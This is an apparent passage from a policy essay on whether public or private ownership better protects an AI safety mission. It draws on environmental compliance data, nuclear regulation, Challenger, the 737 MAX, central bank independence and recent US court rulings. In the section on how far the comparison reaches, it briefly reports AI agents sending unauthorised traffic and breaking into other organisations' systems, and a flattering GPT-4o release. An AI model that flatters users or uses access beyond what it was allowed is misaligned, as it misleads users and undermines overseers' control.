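*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how often public and private facilities in the United States broke the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act, and what happened to them afterwards. The air pollution data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. The drinking water data covered 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of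 the water utilities.

They compared facilities in the same state and year, adjusting for factors including size, earlier breaches, and poverty and unemployment in the surrounding county. The table gives the differences that remained.

| Outcome | Facilities | Public compared with private | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any breach of clean air law in a year | Power plants and hospitals | About 9% more likely | Yes |
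| Serious breach of clean air law | Power plants and hospitals | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Breaches of health standards | Water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test, report or tell the public | Water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a breach | Power plants and hospitals | About 1% less likely | No |
| A fine after a breach | Power plants and hospitals | About 20% less likely | Yes |
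| Formal enforcement after a breach | Water utilities | 3% less likely | No |

The percentages make some small gaps look large. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke clean air law in a typical year, and public ownership raised that figure by about one percentage point. A public water utility would commit one more health breach every 50 years than a private one. The 29% gap in testing and reporting is stronger evidence of a difference in management, because poor water in the local river or well can cause a health breach, while a missed test is usually management's fault.

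The evidence that regulators go easy on public bodies is weaker than the evidence that public bodies break the rules more often. Among the differences in enforcement, only the one in fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro reply that they had records for nearly every facility rather than a sample, so the smaller differences still describe what happened. That is fair, but a 1% difference in sanctions could easily be chance. When they widened the air pollution analysis to large facilities of every type, public ones still had more breaches, but the gap was no longer statistically significant.

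Public facilities may also have harder jobs. Public hospitals often treat patients whom private ones turn away, and a city has to supply water even where no company would want to. The adjustments for local poverty account for only part of this difference. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky himself warned against simplistic conclusions.

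### Why a government finds it hard to punish itself

A fine on a private company takes money from its owners, who can replace the managers responsible. But a fine on a public agency takes money from the taxpayers the regulator is meant to protect, and may leave the agency with less to spend on fixing the problem. A regulator can also threaten to close a private firm, because a competitor will probably replace it, but Konisky and Teodoro observe that the US Environmental Protection Agency could not realistically threaten to shut down the Navy.

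Public agencies can also find it harder than companies to obey the rules. A company can often raise its prices to pay for new equipment, whereas an agency has to persuade politicians to raise taxes or charges. An agency that breaks the rules also has allies who can help it escape the consequences. In the 1970s the Tennessee Valley Authority lost in court over the Tellico Dam, which threatened an endangered fish, and then got Congress to exempt the dam from the law. Regulators have less reason to act against an agency if they expect to be overruled, and they may also sympathise with fellow public servants.

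Konisky and Teodoro did not test these explanations separately, and their data show the outcomes but not what the regulators were thinking. In 1977, the political scientist James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal wrote, "Large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". They suggested that people who want more regulation might do better to leave daily management in private hands.

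The law can make it even harder for a government to punish itself. In 1992 the US Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the federal government for past pollution at a uranium plant at Fernald, because Congress had not clearly waived the government's immunity from such fines. Later that year Congress waived it for hazardous waste. Lawmakers can partly fix the problem, but they have to notice the gap and want to close it.

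If the United States government owned an AI laboratory, it would probably also run the laboratory's safety tester. The American testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, and its staff already report informally to the White House. If the president wanted the laboratory to release a model, the centre would have to challenge its own superior to object. It could more easily criticise a private lab, although the president might favour that lab too.

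### Promoting and regulating nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Commission had even less separation, because it regulated an industry it was also supposed to build. Congress created it in 1946 to run the American nuclear programme, including the weapons plants. According to the NRC's *History*, a 1954 law told the commission both to encourage commercial nuclear power and to regulate its safety. Officials tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the new industry.

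In the mid-1960s, scientists working for the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission updated an earlier estimate of the damage a large reactor accident could do. They calculated that as many as 45,000 people might die in the worst case. The commission did not publish the work, and the public saw the documents only in 1973. The figure probably exaggerated the danger, because the worst case assumed that nearly everything would fail at once. But an agency with no duty to promote reactors would have had less reason to withhold the study.

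The commission could be at least as secretive about the plants it owned. In December 1949 its Hanford site in Washington State, which General Electric operated, deliberately released a large amount of radioactive iodine into the air to help the military learn to detect Soviet plutonium plants. People living downwind found out in 1986. No outside regulator had the power to stop the release, and national security gave officials a reason to hide it.

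Critics eventually persuaded Congress that the two duties conflicted. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law splitting the commission (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and research and development went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

The split did not change attitudes at once. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old habit of promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC. But by the time of the reactor sales two decades later, the NRC had become a strong regulator, and Hausman's result depends on that. A government that sets up an AI regulator should therefore not expect it to be tough in its first few years.

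### Challenger

NASA, the American space agency, was a public body without shareholders, yet it came under pressure to produce. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the private company that made the boosters, had advised against it. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice.

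The president appointed a commission led by former secretary of state William Rogers. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes how NASA had promised more than it could deliver. NASA had told politicians that the shuttle would be routine and economical, which required many flights. In 1985 it planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985, with great strain, and had scheduled 15 for 1986.

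The schedule took time and money from work that kept the shuttle safe. Crews were getting less time to train. NASA cut $83 million from a $285 million budget for spare parts and supplies, then took parts from one shuttle to repair another. Challenger received 45 parts this way before its last flight, and each removal risked damage. Flights were so close together that NASA held Challenger's final readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit.

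Some of the pressure came from paying customers, because the shuttle also launched commercial satellites, and some came from politicians. NASA added Senator Jake Garn and Representative Bill Nelson to flights at short notice. Nelson took the place of Gregory Jarvis, an engineer for the satellite maker Hughes, whom NASA moved to Challenger. A manager told the commission that the political advantages of such late changes outweighed his staff's objections.

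The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pushed for the launch on the day. But the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that Congress and the administration had helped create the schedule pressure that directly contributed to unsafe launches. Both findings can be true because politicians had rewarded a high flight rate for years, so managers knew the consequences of a delay without being told.

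NASA's safety staff could do little to resist pressure to launch Challenger. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion of the cold the night before launch. Warning signs had been available for two years. Seals in the booster joints had shown damage only once in the first nine shuttle missions, but in more than half of the missions after that.

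The House committee thought bad technical judgement was a more basic problem than poor communication. Managers at every level had heard about the problem with the seals but chose to keep flying during a 27-month programme to fix them. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) uses the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for this, the "normalization of deviance", meaning that people gradually come to treat a warning sign as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. NASA later did the same with pieces of foam that struck the shuttle during launch, until one strike led to the loss of Columbia and its seven astronauts in 2003.

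The Challenger disaster shows that public ownership does not remove pressure for output. The House committee blamed the problem partly on NASA's attempt to change from a research agency into something like a competitive business. A state AI laboratory that had to sell access to its models, or show Congress a new one every year, could face similar pressure.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under commercial pressure from its European rival Airbus, which had launched a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet in 2010. Boeing responded by updating the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The new version's larger engines changed how the plane handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor.

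On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. A second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed another 157. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its omission from the pilots' manual, as well as mistakes in maintenance and by the crew.

The US House transportation committee published its own investigation of the two 737 MAX crashes in September 2020, and listed production pressure among the main causes. Boeing had promised airlines that their existing 737 pilots would not need expensive simulator training, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required it. This agreement gave Boeing a financial reason to play down MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the crashes. In 2012, a Boeing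 test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a public regulator, approved the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees, as the law allowed. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the employees who did this work said they had experienced undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

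Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's duties in 1996, much as it had split the Atomic Energy Commission. That was evidently not enough, because the FAA still depended on Boeing's staff for knowledge. The AI accord of September 2026 has a similar weakness because it lets companies choose their own auditors.

The market did punish Boeing, at a cost of roughly $20 billion, but only after 346 people had died. This did not fix the company's problems. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it.

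### How far the comparison reaches

Frontier labs resemble NASA and Boeing most in how they receive warnings. OpenAI's engineers noticed their agents' unauthorised traffic two months before anyone understood it, and its testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o. At NASA, Boeing and OpenAI, the people who noticed a problem did not have the final say, and the decision-makers had a schedule to meet. But the labs responded faster than NASA, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems.

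But failures at frontier labs are much harder to count. Hausman could compare 103 reactors because the NRC had recorded the same kinds of event at each of them for years. Only about half a dozen companies build frontier models, and they have no agreed definition of a reportable failure. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only by searching the records of its own tests. If a state laboratory reported fewer incidents than a private one, it might be safer or looking less carefully.

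AI also lacks a mature regulator. The NRC can keep inspectors permanently at a reactor and order it to close, while the small American AI testing centre relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. The Commerce Department took two models off the market in June, but under export law rather than any safety standard. Hausman's reassuring result therefore applies to private labs only if they get a far stronger regulator than today's.

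Frontier AI may differ most from these industries in the scale of harm. The Challenger and 737 MAX accidents killed people on particular vehicles, and investigators could study the wreckage. NASA then grounded the remaining shuttles for 32 months, and American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. A lab can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June. It could not switch off a stolen copy, and if the first serious accident were large enough, there might be no chance to apply its lessons.

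## Insulating a public AI project from politics

Insulation means rules that keep elected politicians from directing a public body day to day. A state AI laboratory would need some, because the pressure behind the shuttle schedule and the pre-election bank loans came largely from politicians. But any such rule can also block good instructions. A director whom the president cannot dismiss could refuse to release an unsafe model before an election, but could also ignore a president whom voters had elected to make the laboratory more careful.

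Insulating an AI project from politics reduces accountability less than it appears to. Under Bovens's definition, accountability requires a forum that can demand an explanation afterwards and impose consequences, but the forum doesn't have to give orders beforehand. Britain runs its central bank roughly this way. The government sets the inflation target, the Bank of England chooses the interest rate, and the governor must write a public letter to the finance minister whenever inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. In an economic emergency the Treasury can overrule the Bank, but only by an order that it lays before Parliament. An AI law could likewise let ministers overrule a safety decision only in writing and in public, so that voters would know who was responsible.

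### Which decisions to take away from politicians

In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole compared officials who face re-election ("politicians") with officials who don't ("judges"). Officials in their model want to do what they believe is right and to keep their jobs. Most share the public's aims, but some don't, and voters cannot tell which. Elections let voters remove officials with the wrong aims, but they also tempt good officials to pander by making popular decisions they know are wrong.

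In a simplified example with invented numbers, an official decides twice whether to release a model, once before an election and once after. The official knows which choice is right, but voters don't, and the option they favour is right 55% of the time. Four in five officials want the right choice, and the rest always want the wrong one.

| Who decides | Chance that the first decision is right | Chance that the second is right | Right decisions out of two |
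| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | 80% | 80% | 1.60 |
| Politician who wants re-election above all | 55% | 80% | 1.35 |
| Politician who cares more about the decision | 80% | 82% | 1.62 |

The figure is 82% because voters replace anyone who made the unpopular choice. About 23% of the officials they remove have the wrong aims, compared with 20% of all officials, so the election helps only slightly, and it does far more damage if politicians pander. The comparison reverses when voters are better informed. If the popular option were right 90% of the time, even the panderer would get 1.7 decisions right.

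Maskin and Tirole conclude that judges are most useful when voters know little about the right decision, when finding out is costly, and when the decision's results are slow to appear. Decisions about whether a particular model is safe meet all three conditions, because voters cannot see the tests, few people could interpret them, and any damage might appear years later or never.

But Maskin and Tirole would leave the most important decisions to elected officials, who are less likely to pander when they care a great deal about the outcome. They would also give judges less discretion than politicians. Few political decisions are more important than whether to build AI far more capable than people and how much risk of disaster to accept for its benefits, and technical knowledge alone can't settle them. A sensible division would therefore have Congress set the acceptable level of risk and insulated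 officials decide whether each model meets it.

That division works only if the insulated officials share the public's aims. If only half did, perhaps because most came from the labs and hoped to return, the judge would get 1.0 decisions right and the panderer 1.05. How officials are appointed matters at least as much as whether they are protected from dismissal.

### What each tool blocks

The table lists the main ways governments can insulate a public body from politics, what the public loses with each, and how a determined politician could still interfere.

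| Tool | What it mainly blocks | What the public loses | How politicians could get round it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed terms and limits on dismissal | Firing a director who refuses an order | A quick way to remove a bad director | Allege misconduct, or wait for a vacancy |
| Multi-year funding | Punishing the laboratory in the next budget | A yearly chance to question it | Change the funding law |
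| Published charter | Quiet changes of purpose | Some ability to adapt | Exploit vague wording |
| Separate builder and regulator | Burying a bad test result to protect the project | One person to blame for everything | Appoint allies to run both |
| Outside auditors | Hidden edits and skipped tests | Some secrecy that protects the model | Pick a friendly auditor, or ignore the findings |
| Several projects instead of one | Control of the only capable model | An easy way to slow all development at once | Put pressure on each of them |

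A fixed term does little to protect the head of a public AI laboratory unless the law also limits dismissal. Congress gave the FBI director a ten-year term in 1976, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. Multi-year funding mainly helps a laboratory plan further ahead, because with five years of money it need not produce an impressive model for each budget hearing. But the US Constitution limits army appropriations to two years so that Congress must regularly reconsider whether to keep an army, and people who fear a state AI laboratory might want the same limit on its funding.

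Congress can also take away a funding guarantee. It let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, draw its money from the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In July 2025, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half, through a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

A charter is useful against all three forms of political distortion if outsiders can check whether the laboratory is obeying it. An instruction such as "Develop AI safely" is too vague to stop anyone. A rule that the laboratory may not release a model that fails a named test, unless a named official signs a published waiver, would at least make the decision to release it public. Rosenbacke and colleagues want any body that claims a power to stop AI work to show that it has used or tested that power under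 independent observation. They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is better evidence of control than the number of stops, which they would not use as a score.

### Evidence from central banks

Many countries have insulated their central banks from politics, and economists have studied the results for decades. The theoretical case for insulation starts from time inconsistency, the problem that a government that promises low inflation may later be tempted to break its promise. Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a government could make the promise believable by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and who would therefore want to keep it. But the banker should not care about inflation alone, because during a shock such as a jump in oil prices, fighting inflation at any cost can do more harm than good.

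The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, where halting a training run after a failed test costs $6 billion and avoids an expected loss of only $4 billion. A director who gives accidents twice the public's weight would count that loss as $8 billion and halt, so staff would believe the threat to halt. If a war raised the cost of halting to $20 billion, this director would continue the run, as the public would want, while a director who cared only about accidents would still halt it.

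The best-known evidence on central bank independence comes from Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993), who studied 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. It averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, whose banks were among the most independent, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, whose banks were among the least. Independence had no visible relationship with growth or unemployment.

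Later research weakened this result without overturning it. Adam Posen argued that independent central banks and low inflation had a common cause, a strong financial industry that dislikes inflation and defends the bank. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence explained little about inflation once they allowed for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that in developing countries, how often governments replaced the governor predicted inflation, but legal independence did not. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan combined 59 studies in 2010 and found that journals had favoured striking results, but that a real effect remained after correcting for this.

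If Posen is right that central banks stay independent because a powerful industry wants low inflation, an AI laboratory or safety body would need a similar ally. The AI industry is the obvious candidate, but it would defend either one only while its decisions suited the industry.

The public can also judge a central bank's results by the inflation rate. A laboratory that withholds a model has no comparable public figure, so insulating it from politics would reduce accountability more than insulating a central bank does.

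### Insulation under pressure

Turkey's central bank was independent by law when President Erdoğan dismissed its governor, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after Ağbal had raised interest rates to 19%. He was the third governor to lose the job in under two years. Official inflation reached 85% in October 2022, although the war in Ukraine had also raised prices. Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues found in 2008 that central bank reforms had generally lowered inflation most in countries that placed moderate limits on their rulers. The reforms did little where rulers could ignore the law, or where strong institutions already restrained them.

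On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the economy had added 73,000 jobs in July, and lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming without evidence that the numbers were rigged. The law gave her a four-year term but did not limit the president's reasons for dismissing her. An official who published embarrassing test results for a state laboratory's model would be similarly vulnerable to dismissal.

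The bureau's next monthly report after she left showed that the country had lost jobs in June, the first monthly loss since 2020. Career staff compile the numbers using published methods and release them on dates set well in advance, and the commissioner sees them only when they are nearly finished. These procedures protected the figures better than a set term protected the commissioner's job. An AI testing body could do the same by publishing its methods and committing to release dates before it knows any results.

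Auditors inside the government have been less secure in their jobs. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct in federal departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and reasons the law required. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

The Supreme Court then removed much of the legal basis for insulation. Federal law gave Federal Trade Commission members seven-year terms and allowed their dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), Trump dismissed the two Democratic members in March 2025 without claiming any of these grounds. The dismissal letters said only that their continued service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". In *Trump v. Slaughter*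 the Court ruled 6–3 for the president.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the commission enforces the law, which is the president's constitutional job. Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) quotes him as writing that its members "exercise the president’s power, not their own", and so must be responsible to him. Many supporters of elected control of AI would accept this argument for accountability in other contexts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the three dissenters that Congress may limit the reasons for dismissal, and that the ruling gives the president power that even the English Crown lacked. Financial Express' *SCOTUS expands Trump powers over independent govt agencies* adds that similar protections cover more than two dozen other agencies, and that the Court did not clearly say whether those will also be struck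 down.

The majority left an exception for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". A laboratory that only trained and studied models might try to use it. A regulator that ordered companies to withhold models almost certainly could not, because enforcing rules against private parties is executive work. Congress therefore has the least power to protect the officials who can stop a dangerous model.

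The Federal Reserve is the other exception. On 25 August 2025 Trump announced that he was dismissing Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations that she had named two homes as her main residence in mortgage applications before she joined the board. She denied wrongdoing and sued. Judge Jia Cobb kept her in office, finding that the law probably allows dismissal only for conduct in the job and that Cook probably had no fair chance to answer the allegations. The Supreme Court let her stay while it considered the matter. CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reports that the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently from the trade commission, and that Cook remains in her post while her case continues.

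The Court had already explained the distinction in an order of May 2025, which called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the country's first national banks, a history that a new AI laboratory would lack. Cook's case also shows how a president could get round a rule that allows dismissal only for good cause. The allegations came from Bill Pulte, the head of another federal agency, and a government that holds everyone's tax, mortgage and travel records can probably find some irregularity in most officials' lives. An AI law would need to limit good cause to misconduct in office and guarantee a hearing before dismissal.

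Congress could still place an auditor in its own branch, like the comptroller general. The comptroller general heads Congress's audit office for a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. The Court ruled in 1986 that such an official may not carry out laws, so the auditor could inspect a state laboratory and publish findings but not block a release. Congress could also have a contractor run the laboratory, as contractors run most national laboratories. The president could not dismiss the contractor's director directly, though the department could threaten to end the contract.

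### Sharing control between governments

A project could answer to several governments, so that no single president could dismiss its key officials. Forethought describes a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes and an interim charter that its members must renegotiate. It gives two reasons for weighting the votes. Forethought calculates that if every country had one vote, each of about 100 smaller countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. It also thinks the United States would be unlikely to join on those terms.

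Forethought's precedent for the interim charter is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The American member began with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of partners with at least 12.5%, so the United States could block decisions but not make the important ones alone. In 1973, once the system worked, the United States gave up its majority under permanent rules that capped any member at 40%. Whether the United States would do the same with technology that might decide wars is much less certain.

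A rule like Intelsat's would protect well against partisan use. An American president could not use the coalition's model against opponents, or time a release to suit an election, without persuading foreign governments that had nothing to gain from it. Member countries would hold elections in different years, so no single result would replace the whole board. Capture would be harder in one way, because a lobby would have to win over several governments. But member governments might bargain over contracts and data centres, and voters in each country would have trouble finding out who had agreed to what.

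The location of the computers could undo these protections. If they were in Texas, an American president could send in the FBI regardless of the charter. The coalition could split the model's weights between countries so that no member could run it alone, but this would slow the work, and the members would have to trust the engineers who split the weights.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed four institutions that would develop one after another.

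1. Governments would regulate training runs above a threshold of computing, at first 10^26 calculations. Developers would have to notify the government, then submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually obtain approval before training and again before release.
2. An International AI Agency would harmonise these national rules and check that countries applied them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material.
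3. A Secure Chips Agreement would stop countries without certified rules from importing the most advanced AI chips.
4. The United States and its allies would run frontier training in a joint project with companies, starting with a pilot and eventually absorbing the remaining projects.

Under the plan, a developer that refused inspection would not get the chips for its next model. This threat is strong because many steps in making chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less compelling if computing power stopped driving AI progress, or if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

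The proposal is strongest against short-term political thinking, because a treaty is harder to abandon than a domestic policy. But its first step built on President Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked four months after Belfield published the proposal. Its defence against partisan use is mixed. International standards would make it easier to notice when a government singles out one company. But the plan relies on chip export controls, and the Commerce Department used export law to take Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026.

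The international agency would also be responsible for both promoting and regulating AI, a combination that failed at the Atomic Energy Commission. The IAEA has had both duties for nuclear energy since 1957, and before the 1991 Gulf War its inspectors checked the sites Iraq had declared but missed the country's secret weapons programme. Once the joint project had absorbed its rivals, it would have the same risks as any single centralised project, though several governments would share control of it.

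Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) proposes a public-private frontier laboratory for Europe, Canada, Japan and other countries outside the American and Chinese systems. Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle, who developed the idea, point out that European governments created Airbus in the 1960s because no European company could compete with Boeing, and that it is now the world's largest aerospace manufacturer. The plan's summary sets out the laboratory's values but no voting rules, so its insulation from politics would depend on terms the member governments have not negotiated.

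Politics has both helped and hindered Airbus. The founding governments financed new aircraft for decades, which protected the company from short electoral horizons, but they also wanted factories at home. In 2006 the A380 superjumbo fell about two years behind schedule, partly because engineers in Germany and France had used different versions of the same design software and the wiring did not fit. France and Germany later agreed to give up their vetoes over company strategy. An AI equivalent of Airbus would limit partisan use by Washington or Beijing, since users elsewhere would have a model that neither government controls. But it would also add a competitor to the AI race, and its commitment to open infrastructure could make it hard to withhold a dangerous model.

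### Private labs with a public veto

The remaining design leaves private labs to build the models and gives the government a defined power to stop them. In June 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

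*The head of Anthropic proposes limits on model training* (2026), from the Greek news site InfoCom, describes a plan in which government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models. The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. States could set stricter rules than federal law, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for any harm they caused.

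A defined process would improve on what the government did in 2026. Hyperdimensional's *leviathan waking* quotes the executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing and said that nothing in the testing section authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Before that, according to Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the White House had refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to an earlier version of Mythos. The legal basis was unclear, but Anthropic complied. The Cato Institute objected to the Commerce Department's order, arguing that other labs offered models with similar abilities and that the rule of law requires the government to treat like cases alike.

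Published limits would make such unequal treatment easier to prove. If two models exceeded the same limit and the government blocked only one, its developer could use the comparison as evidence in court. Setting limits in advance also helps guard against short-term political thinking. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall by a preset amount so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. A minister who wanted to keep a popular model on sale before an election would have to break a published rule.

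The courts would protect the public less well when the government wrongly allows a model's release than when it wrongly blocks one. A company whose model is wrongly blocked has money, lawyers and a reason to sue. If an official allows the release of a dangerous model as a favour, nobody has suffered a clear injury yet, so probably nobody can sue. After *Slaughter*, the president could dismiss an agency head who refused to do that favour.

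Much therefore depends on what happens when the official does nothing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a federal evaluation before public release, but the federal centre could only recommend changes, not block a model. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. A government could therefore help the industry just by keeping the centre understaffed, as the existing centre already is. OpenAI's reason is that a slow agency could hold up useful products indefinitely, which would be a good reason for most software.

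Drug regulation offers a precedent. Under American law in 1960, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, kept asking the manufacturer of thalidomide for more evidence, which restarted the 60 days each time, although the company contacted her about fifty times. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold, so a drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency hadn't objected. Critics have since blamed the agency for keeping good drugs from patients.

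Capture is the main weakness of Amodei's design. Anthropic, his company, would be subject to the law he proposes, and large developers could afford tests that might keep out smaller ones. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but criticizes Anthropic's conduct. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports his objection that the only federal bill the company had supported would override some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. He suggests writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

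Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that testing models one at a time can work, because scientists cannot reliably tell what a model might do later. Companies could then continue dangerous work with official approval. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the waiting periods are too short to stop AI progress from accelerating. Both objections are about whether the rule would be strict enough, but even a stricter rule would need someone to enforce it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. A ban would leave officials less discretion for lobbyists to exploit.

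A power to block companies' models would also not limit how the government uses the models it buys. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes giving Congress a say before the executive branch deploys a powerful system, loosely modelled on the Senate's vote on senior appointments. Like *AI-Enabled Coups*, the proposal is motivated by the worry that AI could replace the soldiers and civil servants who now restrain a president. A vote in Congress would partly replace that restraint, but the vote would be a weaker check when the president's party held a majority.

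## Which pressure distorts a safety mission more

No design removes either pressure entirely. A president can get round a director's fixed term, and a lab with a public-benefit charter still has to pay for its computing. The two pressures can be compared by how much distortion they cause, meaning the gap between the decision a safety mission calls for and the one the organisation makes. Economists have a well-known model of why public and private owners make different decisions, but it needs adapting to fit AI.

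### What a contract cannot cover

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a company to do so. If a contract could specify everything the government wants, the choice wouldn't matter, because the government could hold a company and a public manager to the same terms. Ownership matters because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

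The manager in the model can put effort into cutting costs (e) and improving quality (i). Effort e saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and the contract is too vague to forbid the drop. Effort i produces a quality improvement worth β(i) after subtracting the cost of the improvement. A unit of effort costs 1, so a manager keeps working until one more unit brings in exactly 1. In the table, c′, b′ and β′ are the changes in c, b and β from that last unit.

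| | Stops cutting costs when | Stops improving quality when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | ½β′ = 1 |
| Public manager | ½λ(c′ − b′) = 1 | ½λβ′ = 1 |

The private owner keeps all the savings and ignores the damage to quality, so cost cutting goes too far. To be paid for a better service, the owner has to renegotiate with the government and gets only half the gain, so quality improves too little. The public manager needs permission for any change, so the damage to quality is considered, but the manager receives at most half the gain from a good idea. The term λ, between 0 and 1, measures how hard the manager is to replace. If λ is low, the government can keep the idea and hire somebody else. Public managers therefore do too little to cut costs and too little to improve quality.

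In Hart and colleagues' model, private ownership always costs less than public ownership, but quality can be better or worse. Private ownership is clearly better when cost cutting does little damage to quality, or when there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives. Public ownership is clearly better when the damage nearly cancels the savings, as long as quality improvements matter little or public managers are almost irreplaceable.

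Frontier AI fits neither case neatly. A lab is tempted to save time, and skipping a month of tests might earn it a few billion dollars while adding a small chance of far greater damage. Hart and colleagues assume that the damage from extra cost cutting never exceeds the savings, but acknowledge that it could. AI may be such a case, which strengthens the argument for public ownership. But quality improvements, including better safety research, also matter enormously in AI, which favours private labs.

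The value of λ is also uncertain. Leading AI researchers are hard to replace, so a state laboratory might have stronger incentives than a state prison, if it could pay enough to keep them. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a later refinement of the model, drops the assumption that public managers are easier to replace and attributes their weak incentives to softer budgets instead. A soft budget is usually a fault, but it could help a safety mission, because a director who expects the government to cover a shortfall loses less by delaying a model.

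### Prisons and safety tests

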